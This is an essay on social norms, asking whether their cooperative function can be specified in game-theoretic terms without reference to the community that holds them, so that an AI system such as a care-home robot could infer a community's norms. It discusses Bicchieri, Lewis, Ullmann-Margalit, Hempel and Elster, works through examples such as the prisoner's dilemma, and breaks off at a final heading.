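# Stating the cooperative function of social norms without reference to the communities that hold them

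## What social norms are, and why an AI system might need to know what they are for

Social norms are informal rules of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow and think ought to be followed. They cover such things as how close to stand to someone, who speaks first at a meeting, and whether to clean a borrowed tool before returning it. Norms are usually backed by sanctions, which are responses by others that reward following a norm or punish breaking it, and which range from silence to exclusion from the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) lists several theories on which norms exist because of what they do for people, such as raising welfare or solving problems of collective action. These theories now interest artificial intelligence researchers because a machine might be able to use information about what norms are for to work out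 which norms a particular community has.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents pick up unfamiliar norms, opens with the example of a care home. A new member of staff has to learn unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing the residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. The newcomer watches, is occasionally reprimanded, and usually learns quickly. A care robot there would face the same task. According to *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone entering a community has to learn what its norms are, whom they apply to and when, and what happens to people who break them.

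Suppose nobody in this home changes the channel until one long-standing resident has nodded, and one afternoon she is in hospital, which has never happened before. If the custom is meant to prevent quarrels among the viewers, a show of hands would work as well. If it is meant to honour her, perhaps the television should stay on her channel. Both explanations fit everything the newcomer has seen so far, and only now do they lead to different choices.

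### Two definitions

In *Norms of Cooperation*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (1990) defined a rule as a social norm in a population if almost every member prefers to conform to it on condition that almost everyone else does, and almost every member believes that almost everyone else does. In her example, she leaves her sneakers at home when she goes to a dinner party because she expects the other guests to wear proper shoes and, given that they will, prefers to wear them too. Fear of the guests' contempt may add a reason, but she treats it as secondary. In a community with a strict norm of truth-telling, a lone foreigner who lies will meet hostility, but a large party of liars would probably end the norm, because members prefer to follow it on condition that almost everyone else does.

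Sixteen years later Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, added normative expectations, meaning that a person also believes enough others expect them to conform, typically because those others think it is an obligation. That belief is enough for some people, while others conform only if they also think somebody might sanction them. Since the belief is about other people's opinions, a norm can survive without much private approval. In Bicchieri's example, many women who wear a veil may see no duty to wear it, but each believes that most people around her think she should.

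A norm in this later sense can exist even when nobody follows it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them owing a favour. An observer would have seen hardly any favours returned, but a norm of returning favours explains why they worked at night.

The 2006 definition is narrower than the earlier one in one respect, because it covers only situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could still gain. Bicchieri classes rules of etiquette as conventions, and these presumably include the rule about shoes at the dinner party. A newcomer has to follow that rule too, so the wider sense of "norm", which includes dress, greetings and queues, suits the care home better.

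In 2012, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast instead started from a public classification of acts. As *Normative Modules* (2024) summarises their model, an institution sorts all behaviour into punishable and not punishable, the sorting is common knowledge, and some form of enforcement makes people prefer unpunished acts. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) separates the scheme for labelling acts from the scheme for penalising them, and treats compliance as simply avoiding whatever the group has labelled punishable.

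An institution can be informal. An essay on AI and democracy for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that the classification can be wholly implicit, so that people can learn it only by watching which acts others choose without penalty, and which tempting acts they avoid or are punished for. Ordinary bystanders do most of the punishing, by mockery, criticism or exclusion. Their punishment differs from private revenge because they apply the shared classification rather than their own sense of right and wrong. The essay starts from classification because norms and rules are what the model has to explain, so they cannot be among its assumptions.

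Li and colleagues build this definition into their test. A move that breaks the hidden norm is still physically possible, but it puts a public mark on whoever made it. Each move has a value of 1 if the norm permits it and 0 if not, and the sanction signal is 1 minus that value.

The two definitions disagree about some cases. Someone who keeps a rule only because other people's expectations seem reasonable, when nobody would ever punish a breach, is following a norm by Bicchieri's account but not by Hadfield and Weingast's classification model. Bicchieri does not count a smoking ban that people obey only to escape the penalty as a social norm, since the penalty is reason enough to obey whatever anyone else does, but the classification model can count it as one. The choice of definition matters in practice for a machine because penalties are often visible and expectations are not. Westra and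 Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, find little agreement on the psychology behind norms and propose a minimal starting point: patterns of conformity that social pressure or sanctions maintain to some degree. A snack queue where people glare at anyone who walks to the front fits all three accounts.

### Habits, preferences and moral convictions

Much regular behaviour has nothing to do with norms but looks just like behaviour that does. The test, under Bicchieri's conditions, is whether the person would act differently if their expectations of other people changed.

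A habit is something a person does routinely, whatever others do or expect. Nearly everyone in the care home brushes their teeth in the morning. Bicchieri writes in *The Rules We Live By* that she would keep brushing hers even if most people stopped, because it is sanitary and she likes the taste of mint.

A preference is a person's ranking of the options. After rain the residents walk round the lawn because they dislike wet grass. A robot that saw forty people keep to the path might conclude that the home forbids walking on the lawn. Bicchieri's closest example is wearing a winter coat in Pittsburgh, where everyone expects everyone else to wear one, but that expectation doesn't affect anyone's decision. People who follow norms also act on preferences, but those preferences depend on what they expect of others. The lawn example also shows why prohibitions are hard to learn. When a rule works,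 the forbidden act does not occur, and Bicchieri holds that nobody can tell from this alone whether a rule or something else is responsible. To tell, one has to find out what people believe and expect.

Moral convictions are commitments that a person keeps regardless of what others do. A nurse with a moral conviction against lying would refuse to lie to a care home resident even if nobody would ever know, and even if all her colleagues lied. For a colleague who tells the truth only as long as the others do, truthfulness is a social norm. The rule is the same for both, but Bicchieri argues that their attitudes to it differ. She concedes in a note that the distinction is less firm than it looks, since survivors of concentration camps have described how even the commitment to human life can give way.

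### Payoffs, equilibria and two kinds of problem

Theories of what norms are for mostly use terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A payoff is a number for how much a person values an outcome, all things considered, so it differs from a sum of money. Bicchieri shows that a selfish player, a benevolent player and a follower of a cooperative norm would each rank the outcomes of the same two-person game differently, even though the sums of money are fixed. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

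A coordination problem has several stable outcomes, and people mainly want to match or fit in with what others do. For example, when a telephone call cuts off, both people want to go on talking. Each may have a preference about who rings back, but either arrangement is better than both ringing at once or both waiting.

A cooperation problem arises when each person gains by not contributing, yet everyone would be better off if all contributed than if no one did. Bicchieri's example is saving electricity in a hot summer. If enough households cut back, everyone benefits, but a household that keeps its air conditioning at full power benefits most. People who cared only about their own comfort and costs would therefore all leave it on, and that bad outcome would be an equilibrium. A norm of restraint may change what people prefer to do, and in Bicchieri's later account it turns the cooperation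 problem into a coordination problem for those who follow it.

### From individual preferences to norms

Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people would want, has largely started from individuals. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, object that such methods fit a system to individuals, or to an aggregate of them, and miss the dynamics of groups. The robot could not work out who may touch the remote control from what each resident likes to watch. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, adds that a society's rules change, so a fixed document such as a constitution is not enough to align a machine with them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that as agents blind to norms take over driving, remote work and moderation,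 they could wear away the informal understandings on which social order depends. Norms may, however, be easier for a machine to learn than human values, since nobody has a satisfactory definition of those values, whereas people learn the norms of a new workplace all the time.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses the term normative competence for the skill of detecting sanctions, connecting them with the behaviour that drew them, and adjusting. A newcomer with that skill may still not know what to do on the afternoon when the resident is in hospital. For such cases, some researchers want the machine to reason about a norm's function, meaning an effect that explains why the norm exists or persists. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements that rational parties would form, partly so that they can adapt as the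 human social world changes. To guess what viewers would agree on about the television, a machine needs some idea of the problem they need to solve. Others doubt that machines should look to function, because communities also enforce what the literature calls silly rules, whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Wynn and colleagues count dress codes and greeting rituals among them.

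### Three kinds of circularity

Suppose someone says that the snack queue exists to stop people from pushing in. People can push in only where there is already a queue, so this explains the norm by a problem that the norm itself created. Bicchieri noted in 1990 that, more generally, people can often define the objective a norm serves only by using some norm. An account is circular if it relies on the thing it is meant to account for. This description covers three different faults, and a theory can have one without the others.

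If a norm is defined as a rule backed by sanctions, and a sanction as a penalty for breaking a norm, the definitions are circular and explain neither term. Hadfield and Weingast avoid this by starting from labels and costs. A definition based on expectations, which sanctions usually accompany, also avoids it, provided that one can describe the expectations without referring to norms. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless uses Bicchieri's theory as an example to argue that theorists cannot treat individual attitudes and preferences as prior to norms in this way. If he is right, "prefers to conform" may already contain part of the concept it is meant to define.

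An explanation is circular when the cause it cites already includes what it is meant to explain. Suppose a theorist says that the younger person rings back after a dropped call because both speakers live in a society with great regard for age. This could predict their behaviour very well, but it assumes that both see the situation in the same way and know that they do. Bicchieri objects that this assumption leaves out much of the coordination problem. Self-fulfilling expectations are not circular in this sense. People queue because they expect others to queue, and seeing the queue then confirms the expectation. This is a legitimate explanation because each step causes a later one, but it doesn't explain how the expectations arose, a limit Bicchieri acknowledges in her own conditions.

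An inference from data is circular when the data support the conclusion only if one already assumes it. Suppose a robot sees a resident frown as a visitor crosses the room. If it records the frown as a sanction because it already believes that crossing is forbidden, it cannot then use the frown as evidence for the prohibition, since the resident may be frowning because of a sore back. The inference is also circular if the robot decides who belongs to the group by checking who keeps the rule, and then finds that members of the group keep it. Starting from a guess is harmless so long as later observations could overturn it. A sound definition does not prevent circularity, because a robot equipped with Hadfield and Weingast's model must still decide which sighs and silences are punishments.

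A statement of a norm's function is a community-free specification if it uses no concept whose application depends on the norms of the community studied. For a norm of queueing for snacks, "it lets people reach the snacks without colliding" seems to qualify, but "it stops people from pushing in" does not, because what counts as pushing in depends on the community's norms. The question is whether anyone can give a community-free specification of how social norms help solve coordination and cooperation problems. If so, could an observer who started with that specification, but without knowing the community's norms, infer from behaviour which norms the community has and how they extend to new cases?

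## Norms as solutions to coordination and cooperation problems

Game theory might provide a way to specify the cooperative function of norms without reference to the communities that hold them. A description of a game lists the players, their available actions and the resulting payoffs, and it doesn't have to mention a norm. David Lewis, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Cristina Bicchieri have each used games to explain conventions or norms.

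### Lewis's definition of a convention

Suppose that residents with walking frames often meet head-on in a narrow corridor of the care home. They can pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and otherwise they collide. Nobody minds which side people use. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on problems like this one. He was developing an idea from David Hume, who gave the example of two men rowing a boat in time with each other without any agreement.

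Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, concerns a regularity R in how members of a population P act in a recurrent situation S. In the corridor, R is keeping right, P is the residents, and S is two residents meeting. R is a convention if the five conditions below hold and are common knowledge in P, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

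1. Everyone conforms to R. All the residents keep right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform to R.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. All of them would rather pass than collide.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, provided that at least all but one do. An equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by changing sides alone. Lewis adds that people want the last straggler to keep right too.
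5. Everyone would prefer general conformity to some other regularity, R′, provided that at least all but one conformed to that, and nobody could follow both at once. Keeping left is such an alternative, so the choice of side is arbitrary.

Lewis's final version allows for exceptions by replacing "everyone" with "almost everyone". The philosopher Tyler Burge objected to the last condition on other grounds. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, so whether there are alternatives must depend on the situation and not on what people think about it. This would help an outside observer, who could work out the alternatives without asking anyone.

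The population P is harder to identify, because all five conditions are about its members and Lewis leaves open who they are. If the delivery drivers walk down whichever side is nearer, keeping right may be a convention among the residents but not among everyone who uses the corridor. The conditions also hold for the residents over eighty, and for those whose surnames begin with M, because they keep right when they meet one another. An observer can use the definition to test a proposed population, but not to single one out. Situation S raises a similar difficulty. Bicchieri points out in *The Rules We Live By* that a convention lasts only if people recognise new encounters as cases of S, and that Lewis assumes they share standards for doing so.

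Some stable arrangements don't fit Lewis's account. The economist Robert Sugden described a convention of property in which whoever already holds a thing insists on keeping it and the other person gives way. Two residents might use this convention to settle who gets an armchair. As long as a quarrel would be worse than giving way, neither gains by acting differently. But the resident in the chair doesn't want the other to insist as well, so the residents don't prefer that everyone do the same.

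### Ullmann-Margalit's three classes

In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), Ullmann-Margalit covered more kinds of problem. She argued that certain norms are possible solutions to difficulties that arise from a situation's structure as a game. She distinguished three classes.

Coordination norms settle matters such as which side of the road to drive on. When people keep facing the same coordination problem, they repeat a solution that works until it becomes a norm. When the problem is new, an authority may issue a norm.

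Prisoner's dilemma norms deal with cooperation problems, of which the prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-person case. They include norms of keeping promises, contributing to a public library and refusing to desert one's fellow soldiers. Ullmann-Margalit considered several remedies for desertion, including a high risk of physical harm to anyone who flees, discipline backed by punishment, and a sense of honour.

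Norms of partiality, such as those of private property, protect an unequal state of affairs that favours one party.

Ullman-Margalit claimed that norms fit certain problems, and she set aside the mechanisms that bring norms into existence. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, found this claim hard to pin down and listed four readings of it, from a mere match between norm and problem to the thesis that norms result from such situations. Specifying a norm's cooperative function without reference to a community requires only the match, though explaining why norms exist would require more. Sunstein (2015), in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, judged her treatment of coordination and prisoner's dilemma norms still convincing, but thought that much work remained on partiality.

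### A prisoner's dilemma with sanctions

Two agency workers are on duty for one day in separate wings of the care home. Each must decide whether to restock a trolley that the other will use. Restocking counts as cooperating and leaving the trolley empty as defecting. If both restock, each saves 3 minutes. If only one does, she saves nothing and the other saves 5. If neither does, each saves 1. Suppose for now that they care only about saving time.

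Each worker does better by not restocking, whatever the other does. If the other restocks, she saves 5 minutes instead of 3, and if the other doesn't, she saves 1 minute instead of 0. So neither restocks, and each saves 1 minute when she could have saved 3 if both had restocked.

If every defection brings a sanction that lowers the defector's payoff by s, defecting yields 5 − s against a cooperator and 1 − s against a defector. Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3 > 5 − s, that is, if s > 2. It is better against a defector if 0 > 1 − s, that is, if s > 1. So when s is more than 2, cooperating is the best choice whatever the other worker does. When s is between 1 and 2, each worker prefers to restock only if the other doesn't, so in the stable outcomes exactly one of them restocks.

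This calculation assumes that someone will impose the sanction. But somebody has to notice the empty trolley and complain, and may prefer to leave that to a colleague. Agreeing to cooperate doesn't remove the difficulty either because, as Piper notes, the same dilemma can arise over whether to keep the agreement.

Permanent colleagues have another remedy: each can stop restocking for someone who has let her down. Sugden's example is a pair of academics who exchange houses every summer and must each decide whether to leave the other's house tidy. Suppose each worker cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again, and that after each day there is a chance d that they will work together again. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d) in total and defecting at once is worth 5 + d/(1 − d), so cooperation is worth more if d is greater than one half. This works even if neither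 worker cares about norms, but the two could equally well settle into never restocking.

### Bicchieri's conditional version

In Bicchieri's account, the loss from defecting depends on what the other person does. A worker who leaves the trolley empty although her colleague restocked has broken a norm of cooperation. If neither restocks, she has no reason to reproach herself. Let c be the loss from defecting against a cooperator. Defecting is then worth 5 − c if the other person cooperates and still 1 if the other person defects.

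When c is greater than 2, each worker does best by making the same choice as her colleague. The game has become a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both restock and one in which neither does. A worker's better choice depends on how much she trusts her colleague. She should restock only if she thinks the chance that her colleague will do so is greater than 1/(c − 1), which is one half when c is 3.

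In the utility function in the appendix to *The Rules We Live By*, a constant k measures how sensitive a person is to the norm. Bicchieri multiplies k by the loss that a breach causes the victim. She subtracts the result from the victim's utility as well as from the offender's, because people who care about a norm also dislike being let down. In the trolley game the victim loses 3 minutes compared with mutual cooperation, so a worker with k = 1 values the outcomes as in the last column below.

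| Outcome for one worker | Minutes saved | Sanction of 3 on every defection | Cost of 3 only for defecting against a cooperator | Bicchieri's function, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| She cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| She defects, the other cooperates | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

Any k above two thirds produces the two equilibria, but the victim's resentment makes cooperation riskier. At k = 1 the offender loses 3, as in the simpler version, but restocking is now the better choice for a worker only if she is more than 80 per cent confident that her colleague will too, up from 50 per cent.

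Only the conditional version, in which the choice depends on expectations, describes a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. She finds support for it in experiments with repeated games of this type, where cooperation starts high and then falls steeply once some players defect. People with an unconditional preference for cooperating would have kept cooperating after others defected.

### How sharp is the line between conventions and social norms?

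Bicchieri holds that a convention solves an existing coordination problem, while a social norm turns a situation of conflicting interests into a coordination game. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argued in 2018 against drawing a sharp line between the two.

Some of Bicchieri's own examples favour his view, and she grants that the boundary is blurred in real life. A trader who gives the wrong hand signal on a stock exchange floor loses a sale but harms nobody else. A reckless driver endangers other people, and they blame him for it. She expects conventions to turn into social norms when a breach harms others or the convention comes to signal status. Footbinding in China, an example she takes from Mackie's earlier work, may have begun with a dancer at court, and it became a requirement for marriage. Lewis had also argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people know that others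 expect and prefer them to conform, and reproach anyone who doesn't. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, because rational people could in theory keep a convention going without ever regarding it as a norm.

Another reason for doubt is that someone who knew only what people now prefer could easily confuse the trolley game with a conditional cost of 3 with the stag hunt, a standard game that goes back to the eighteenth century. In the stag hunt, two people who hunt a stag together get 2 each, anyone who hunts hares gets 1, and a person who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. The stag hunt is a coordination problem from the start, but both games have one equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and a worse one in which nobody does. In both, a player should cooperate if the chance that the other will is above one half.

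Stag hunters may also come to need sanctions. Suppose a stag escapes if any one of ten hunters leaves his post, and each hunter expects each of the other nine to stay with a probability of 0.9. All nine will stay only about 39 per cent of the time. Hunting the stag is worth about 0.77 on average to each hunter, less than a hare, so the group has good reason to punish those who wander off. Once it does, a convention that began in everyone's interest has the expectations and penalties of a social norm.

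In *Social norms*, Young does not separate conventions from social norms. He gives all social norms the same function, coordinating people's expectations in interactions with more than one equilibrium. That covers the corridor, the stag hunt and the permanent colleagues with their trolleys. An outside observer would do well to follow him, because sorting a community's rules into conventions and social norms already requires knowing what people there expect of one another.

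### A formal specification

These accounts suggest what a community-free specification would look like. Let a game G consist of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff uᵢ for each player i from every combination of actions. Let b be the situation without the rule. A rule r assigns an action to each player, perhaps depending on something that all of them can see. The specification is then a function F from a game and a starting point to a set of rules:

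For a game G and a baseline b, F(G, b) is the set of rules that meet two conditions. Every player gets a higher payoff under the rule than under b, and no player can gain by being the only one to depart from it.

A rule solves the problem if it leaves everyone better off than they would be without a rule and is stable once people follow it.

Suppose passing in the corridor is worth 1 and colliding is worth 0. If people without a rule choose sides at random, they pass half the time and get 0.5 on average. Everyone gets 1 if they all keep right or all keep left, and both rules are stable, so F contains both. An observer who knows the function of the corridor rule still has to watch the residents to learn which side they use.

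Two friends want to eat dinner together, but one prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. Each gets 2 at their favourite restaurant, 1 at the other, and nothing if they fail to meet. In the equilibrium where they choose independently and at random, each gets two thirds on average. Both do better under several stable rules, including "always Luigi's", "always Fabio's", and going wherever a single coin toss sends them, which gives each friend 1.5 on average.

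For the agency workers, F contains nothing. The only stable outcome of their one-day game is that neither restocks, which is also what happens without a rule. A norm of restocking would make both better off, but it isn't stable unless something is added to the game, such as a sanction, the prospect of working together again, or a concern for the norm itself.

### What the game does not supply

F yields a result only after someone has specified the game, starting with its players. If only the two workers count as players, covering up each other's late arrivals may leave both better off, and the practice may be stable. If the residents also count, the rule fails because they wait longer for breakfast. F doesn't determine whether the residents belong in the game, and Lewis's definition has the same gap.

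Whoever describes the game also has to decide which actions count as distinct. For the dropped telephone call, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives each person two options, ringing back or waiting. Bicchieri describes the same situation as a choice between having the original caller ring again and taking turns. Taking turns is a rule about a series of calls, so it can't appear in a list of actions for one call. Piper imagines a pair in which one person has arthritic hands, and both can see that the other should ring. To include that rule, the description of the game has to mention hands. Similarly, whether a half-filled trolley in the care home counts as restocked may depend on what the staff there regard as good enough.

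The answer can change entirely depending on what people would do without the rule. If the two friends would otherwise choose restaurants at random, a coin toss is an improvement for both. If they have always gone to Luigi's, the coin toss lowers one friend's payoff by half a point on average, and F contains no rule. Either starting point is valid in game theory. Piper doubted that there is any reason to suppose people ever lived without norms of this kind. If they never did, b is imaginary, and the theorist has to decide how people would behave in it.

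The payoffs also come from outside, and they cause the most trouble because they may already contain the norm.

### The material game and the game as people value it

A material game consists of the actions open to people and their physical or monetary results, before anyone's values or norms are considered. The minutes in the trolley example describe a material game. In the game as people value it, the payoffs may also include affection, pride and the wish to do what others expect.

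Bicchieri's rankings for a prisoner's dilemma with monetary payoffs show how far the two games can differ. In the table, the first letter is the person's own choice and the second is the other player's, with C for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Kind of person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Selfish | DC, CC, DD, CD |
| Benevolent | CC, DD, CD, DC |
| Altruistic | CD, CC, DD, DC |
| Follower of a cooperative norm | CC, DD, DC, CD |

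Only the selfish person sees a prisoner's dilemma here. The other three all cooperate with someone they expect to cooperate, so their cooperation doesn't show which kind they are. To tell the benevolent person from the norm follower, Bicchieri proposes an experiment with only two choices, being exploited or exploiting the other. The benevolent person should accept being exploited if they don't lose too much by it, while the norm follower has no reason to accept it.

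Suppose a theorist says that the norm of restocking exists because it solves a prisoner's dilemma, but takes the payoffs from how the workers feel today. Because they would now feel bad about letting a colleague down, taking advantage of her is worth 2 to them instead of 5. With that payoff, there is no prisoner's dilemma for the norm to solve. To recover the dilemma, the theorist has to add back the 3 points that the workers lose because they care about the norm. The theorist therefore needs payoffs without this reduction to describe the problem, and payoffs with it to explain why the solution is stable. Using one set of payoffs for both hides the change that the norm has made.

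The opposite mistake is also possible, because a wish to conform can create a coordination problem that has no material basis. Ullmann-Margalit imagined a society in which everyone cares about conformity more than anything else. According to Sunstein's review in The New Rambler, she thought that coordination problems would be pervasive there if everyone knew this about everyone else, and that even the colour of people's socks could be one. A theorist who started from these payoffs could credit almost any uniform habit with solving a coordination problem.

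Piper made a related objection to Ullmann-Margalit. She argued that two wholly self-interested people can't escape the prisoner's dilemma by any means within it, and that people moved by a sense of honour were never in it. Changing their motives therefore removes the dilemma rather than solving it. She also treated coercion as an intervention from outside, and the example of the agency workers supports her, since their one-day game includes no sanction. Repetition is a better reply to her, because the permanent colleagues can be as selfish as before and still cooperate. But it helps only people who expect to meet again, and it changes the game from a single choice to a series.

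Bicchieri's transformation describes how a norm persists once people care about it, but k has to come from the community, so it cannot be part of a community-free specification. It also doesn't explain why people care. Lahno (2016) concluded in *Norms as Equilibria* that a pure theory of rational choice cannot in principle fully account for the motivating power of norms.

A specification that avoids the community's norms would therefore start from the material game. Even this requires assumptions about what people value, since saving three minutes benefits only someone who wants the time. An observer could assume that people nearly everywhere prefer more time to less and want to avoid being hurt. If only these preferences count, the long-standing resident's nod and a show of hands are equally good ways to choose a television channel. The observer would have to learn from the viewers whether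 they also want to honour the resident.

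## When a norm's useful effect counts as its function

A rule can leave everyone better off and be stable, as the specification F requires, and still exist for some other reason. Suppose the care home's staff take their breaks at different times. Each wing always has someone on duty, everyone benefits, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change their break time. The custom may have begun, and may continue, because the staff room has only three chairs. In that case, cover on the wings is an effect of the custom but not its function, because it doesn't explain why the custom exists or persists.

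Bicchieri argues that theories that treat norms as efficient means to social welfare overlook this difference. She calls their reasoning *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, the mistake of assuming that one thing caused another because it came first. Many norms are inefficient, including discriminatory ones, and others are too rigid to cope with new cases. Even when a norm does promote cooperation or fairness, it is usually only one of several ways to do so, and often nobody can rank them by efficiency. A norm can also last when people privately think it useless, because nobody wants to be the first to break it openly.

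### Hempel's two demands

The philosopher Carl Hempel examined this kind of reasoning in *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959). A beating heart circulates the blood and also makes a sound, but only circulation counts as its function, because the body needs circulation to work properly. Social scientists have reasoned about customs in the same way. For the television, the argument would go like this. A home works properly only if quarrels over the channel are rare. Letting the long-standing resident decide keeps them rare. This home works properly, so it has that custom.

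The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises could also be true of a home where the viewers vote or keep a rota. Hempel called such alternatives functional equivalents. Unless a theorist can rule out all the alternatives, the premises show only that the home has some arrangement that prevents quarrels. F gives only this weaker kind of conclusion for the corridor, where it returns both keeping right and keeping left.

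Hempel also required a criterion for working properly that is independent of the custom being explained. If a home works properly whenever its residents follow its customs, then every custom helps it work properly by definition, and no observation could show otherwise. Injuries, hours of sleep and requests to move out are better measures because an inspector could record them without knowing the customs, though the inspector would still have to decide how many sleepless nights are too many.

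Meeting both demands still leaves a gap, because needing something doesn't bring it about. Hempel argued that a functional analysis can predict a trait only if the system regulates itself, meaning it tends to develop or restore whatever it needs. Physiologists have plenty of evidence that bodies do this, but a theorist of norms has to show that communities do it too.

### Elster, Cohen and the missing mechanism

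The social theorist Jon Elster made this gap central to his criticism of functional explanation. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), he argued that a function explains a pattern of behaviour in a group only if five conditions are met.

1. The function is an effect of the pattern.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who produce the effect don't intend it.
4. The group doesn't recognise the effect, or at least doesn't recognise what causes it.
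5. The effect keeps the pattern going through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

Elster complained that social scientists often establish the benefit but merely assume the feedback loop. His third and fourth conditions distinguish functional explanations from ordinary explanations that cite people's reasons. Residents who keep right to avoid collisions know why they do it, so their behaviour can be explained without a hidden feedback loop. Writers on norms mostly use "function" more loosely, to include benefits that people recognise.

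*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* describes a cooking custom that illustrates how hard it is to show that a feedback loop exists. In some Latin American groups, cooks add a handful of ash to the pot when they prepare maize, and most can give no reason except tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which helps prevent pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. The custom therefore has an effect that is beneficial, unintended and unrecognised. Perhaps families that used ash stayed healthier and had more children to teach, or perhaps neighbours copied healthy households. In either case, the health benefit would help sustain the custom, as the feedback loop requires. But if cooks use ash only because their relatives would otherwise scold them, the custom would continue even without the health benefit.

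The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). On his account, a norm is explained by an earlier fact about the community, that such a norm would benefit it, and not by the later benefit itself. Cohen thought that a theorist could have good evidence for this without knowing the mechanism, just as naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that animals had useful organs because the organs were useful. If communities that live on maize nearly all use ash, and communities with other sources of niacin don't, the benefit probably helps explain the practice.

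Elster replied that a correlation of this kind may have another source. For example, communities that live on maize might also cook over open fires, and so have ash to hand. A theorist could check this by finding communities with open fires but no maize. Cohen's kind of evidence can therefore be strong, but it has to come from many communities with different needs, so someone who has studied only one community needs to identify a mechanism.

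### History and present role

Theorists who look for a norm's function may be asking about its past or about what it does now. In *The functions of institutions* (2019), the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala distinguish an institution's etiological function, which explains why it exists and persists, from its teleological function, the purpose it serves. They argue that the etiological function of institutions is to promote cooperation, because the benefits of cooperation keep institutions going, and that their teleological function is to secure values through norms.

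Suppose the care home introduced wide gaps in the snack queue to prevent infection during a flu outbreak. Years later, residents still leave them because people with walking frames need the room. Preventing infection explains why the gaps began, but not why they have lasted. The manager tells visitors that the gaps show respect for dignity. Dignity may be a good reason to keep the gaps or redesign the queue, but it doesn't explain them unless it has influenced what residents do.

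A newcomer sees only the queue's present effects. These may be what sustains it, but useful side effects would look the same. If an effect counts as a norm's function only when it explains why the norm persists, the newcomer also needs to know at least some of the queue's recent history. Function must be defined this way if it is to be evidence about which norms a community has.

### Why stability is no evidence of usefulness

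Game theory gives little support for skipping a norm's history and arguing that it would have died out if it did nobody any good. Under the folk theorem, when patient players expect to keep meeting, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets a higher average payoff than the lowest the others could force on them.

In the trolley game, suppose one worker restocks every day and her colleague only every second day. The diligent worker saves 3 minutes on the first day and nothing on the second, an average of 1.5 a day. Her colleague saves 3 and then 5, an average of 4. Both do better than the 1 minute that either could secure by never restocking. If each stops cooperating for good once the other departs from this pattern, the pattern is stable when the chance of working together again each day is above about 84 per cent. Equal sharing only needs a chance above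 one half, so either rule can last when the chance is high enough for the unequal one.

This arrangement is lopsided, but it is still better than having no rule. Sanctions can also sustain rules that are no better than having none. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson argued in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) that if people punish those who break a rule, and also punish those who fail to punish, the rule can be stable whatever it requires.

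Suppose the care home's staff must fold towels into triangles, which takes each of them 2 minutes a day and helps nobody. They shun anyone who folds squares, and anyone who refuses to join in the shunning. Being shunned is as unpleasant as losing 10 minutes, and shunning someone is as unpleasant as losing 1. Nobody gains by being the only one to fold squares or refuse to shun, although everyone would save 2 minutes a day without the rule. The same threat would work equally well to make staff restock trolleys.

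The argument depends on people being willing to punish, but Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that each person gains by leaving punishment to others. They suggest that a slight tendency to copy the majority can be enough to keep punishment going, once people also punish those who shirk it. Whatever the reason, people do punish those who don't cooperate, even in encounters that will never be repeated, according to laboratory and field evidence cited in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003).

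A simpler mechanism would make useless rules even easier to sustain. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* attributes much enforcement to feelings about what is familiar. People tend to like familiar behaviour and find unexpected behaviour unpleasant, so they are friendlier to someone who acts in the usual way. If that is right, any habit that becomes common enough will lead to some sanctions against people who depart from it, whether or not the habit is useful.

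Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) accept in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that shared standards of appropriate behaviour often help people cooperate but can also stabilise bad behaviour. If useful and useless rules are about equally likely to survive once people enforce them, a rule's survival does not change the odds that it is useful.

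Competition between groups might favour useful norms. A group with harmful rules may shrink, lose members to its neighbours or copy their ways, which would be the kind of feedback loop Elster required. Evidence for this would have to come from comparing the fortunes of many groups, since one group's stable rule would still show very little.

### Silly rules as information about enforcement

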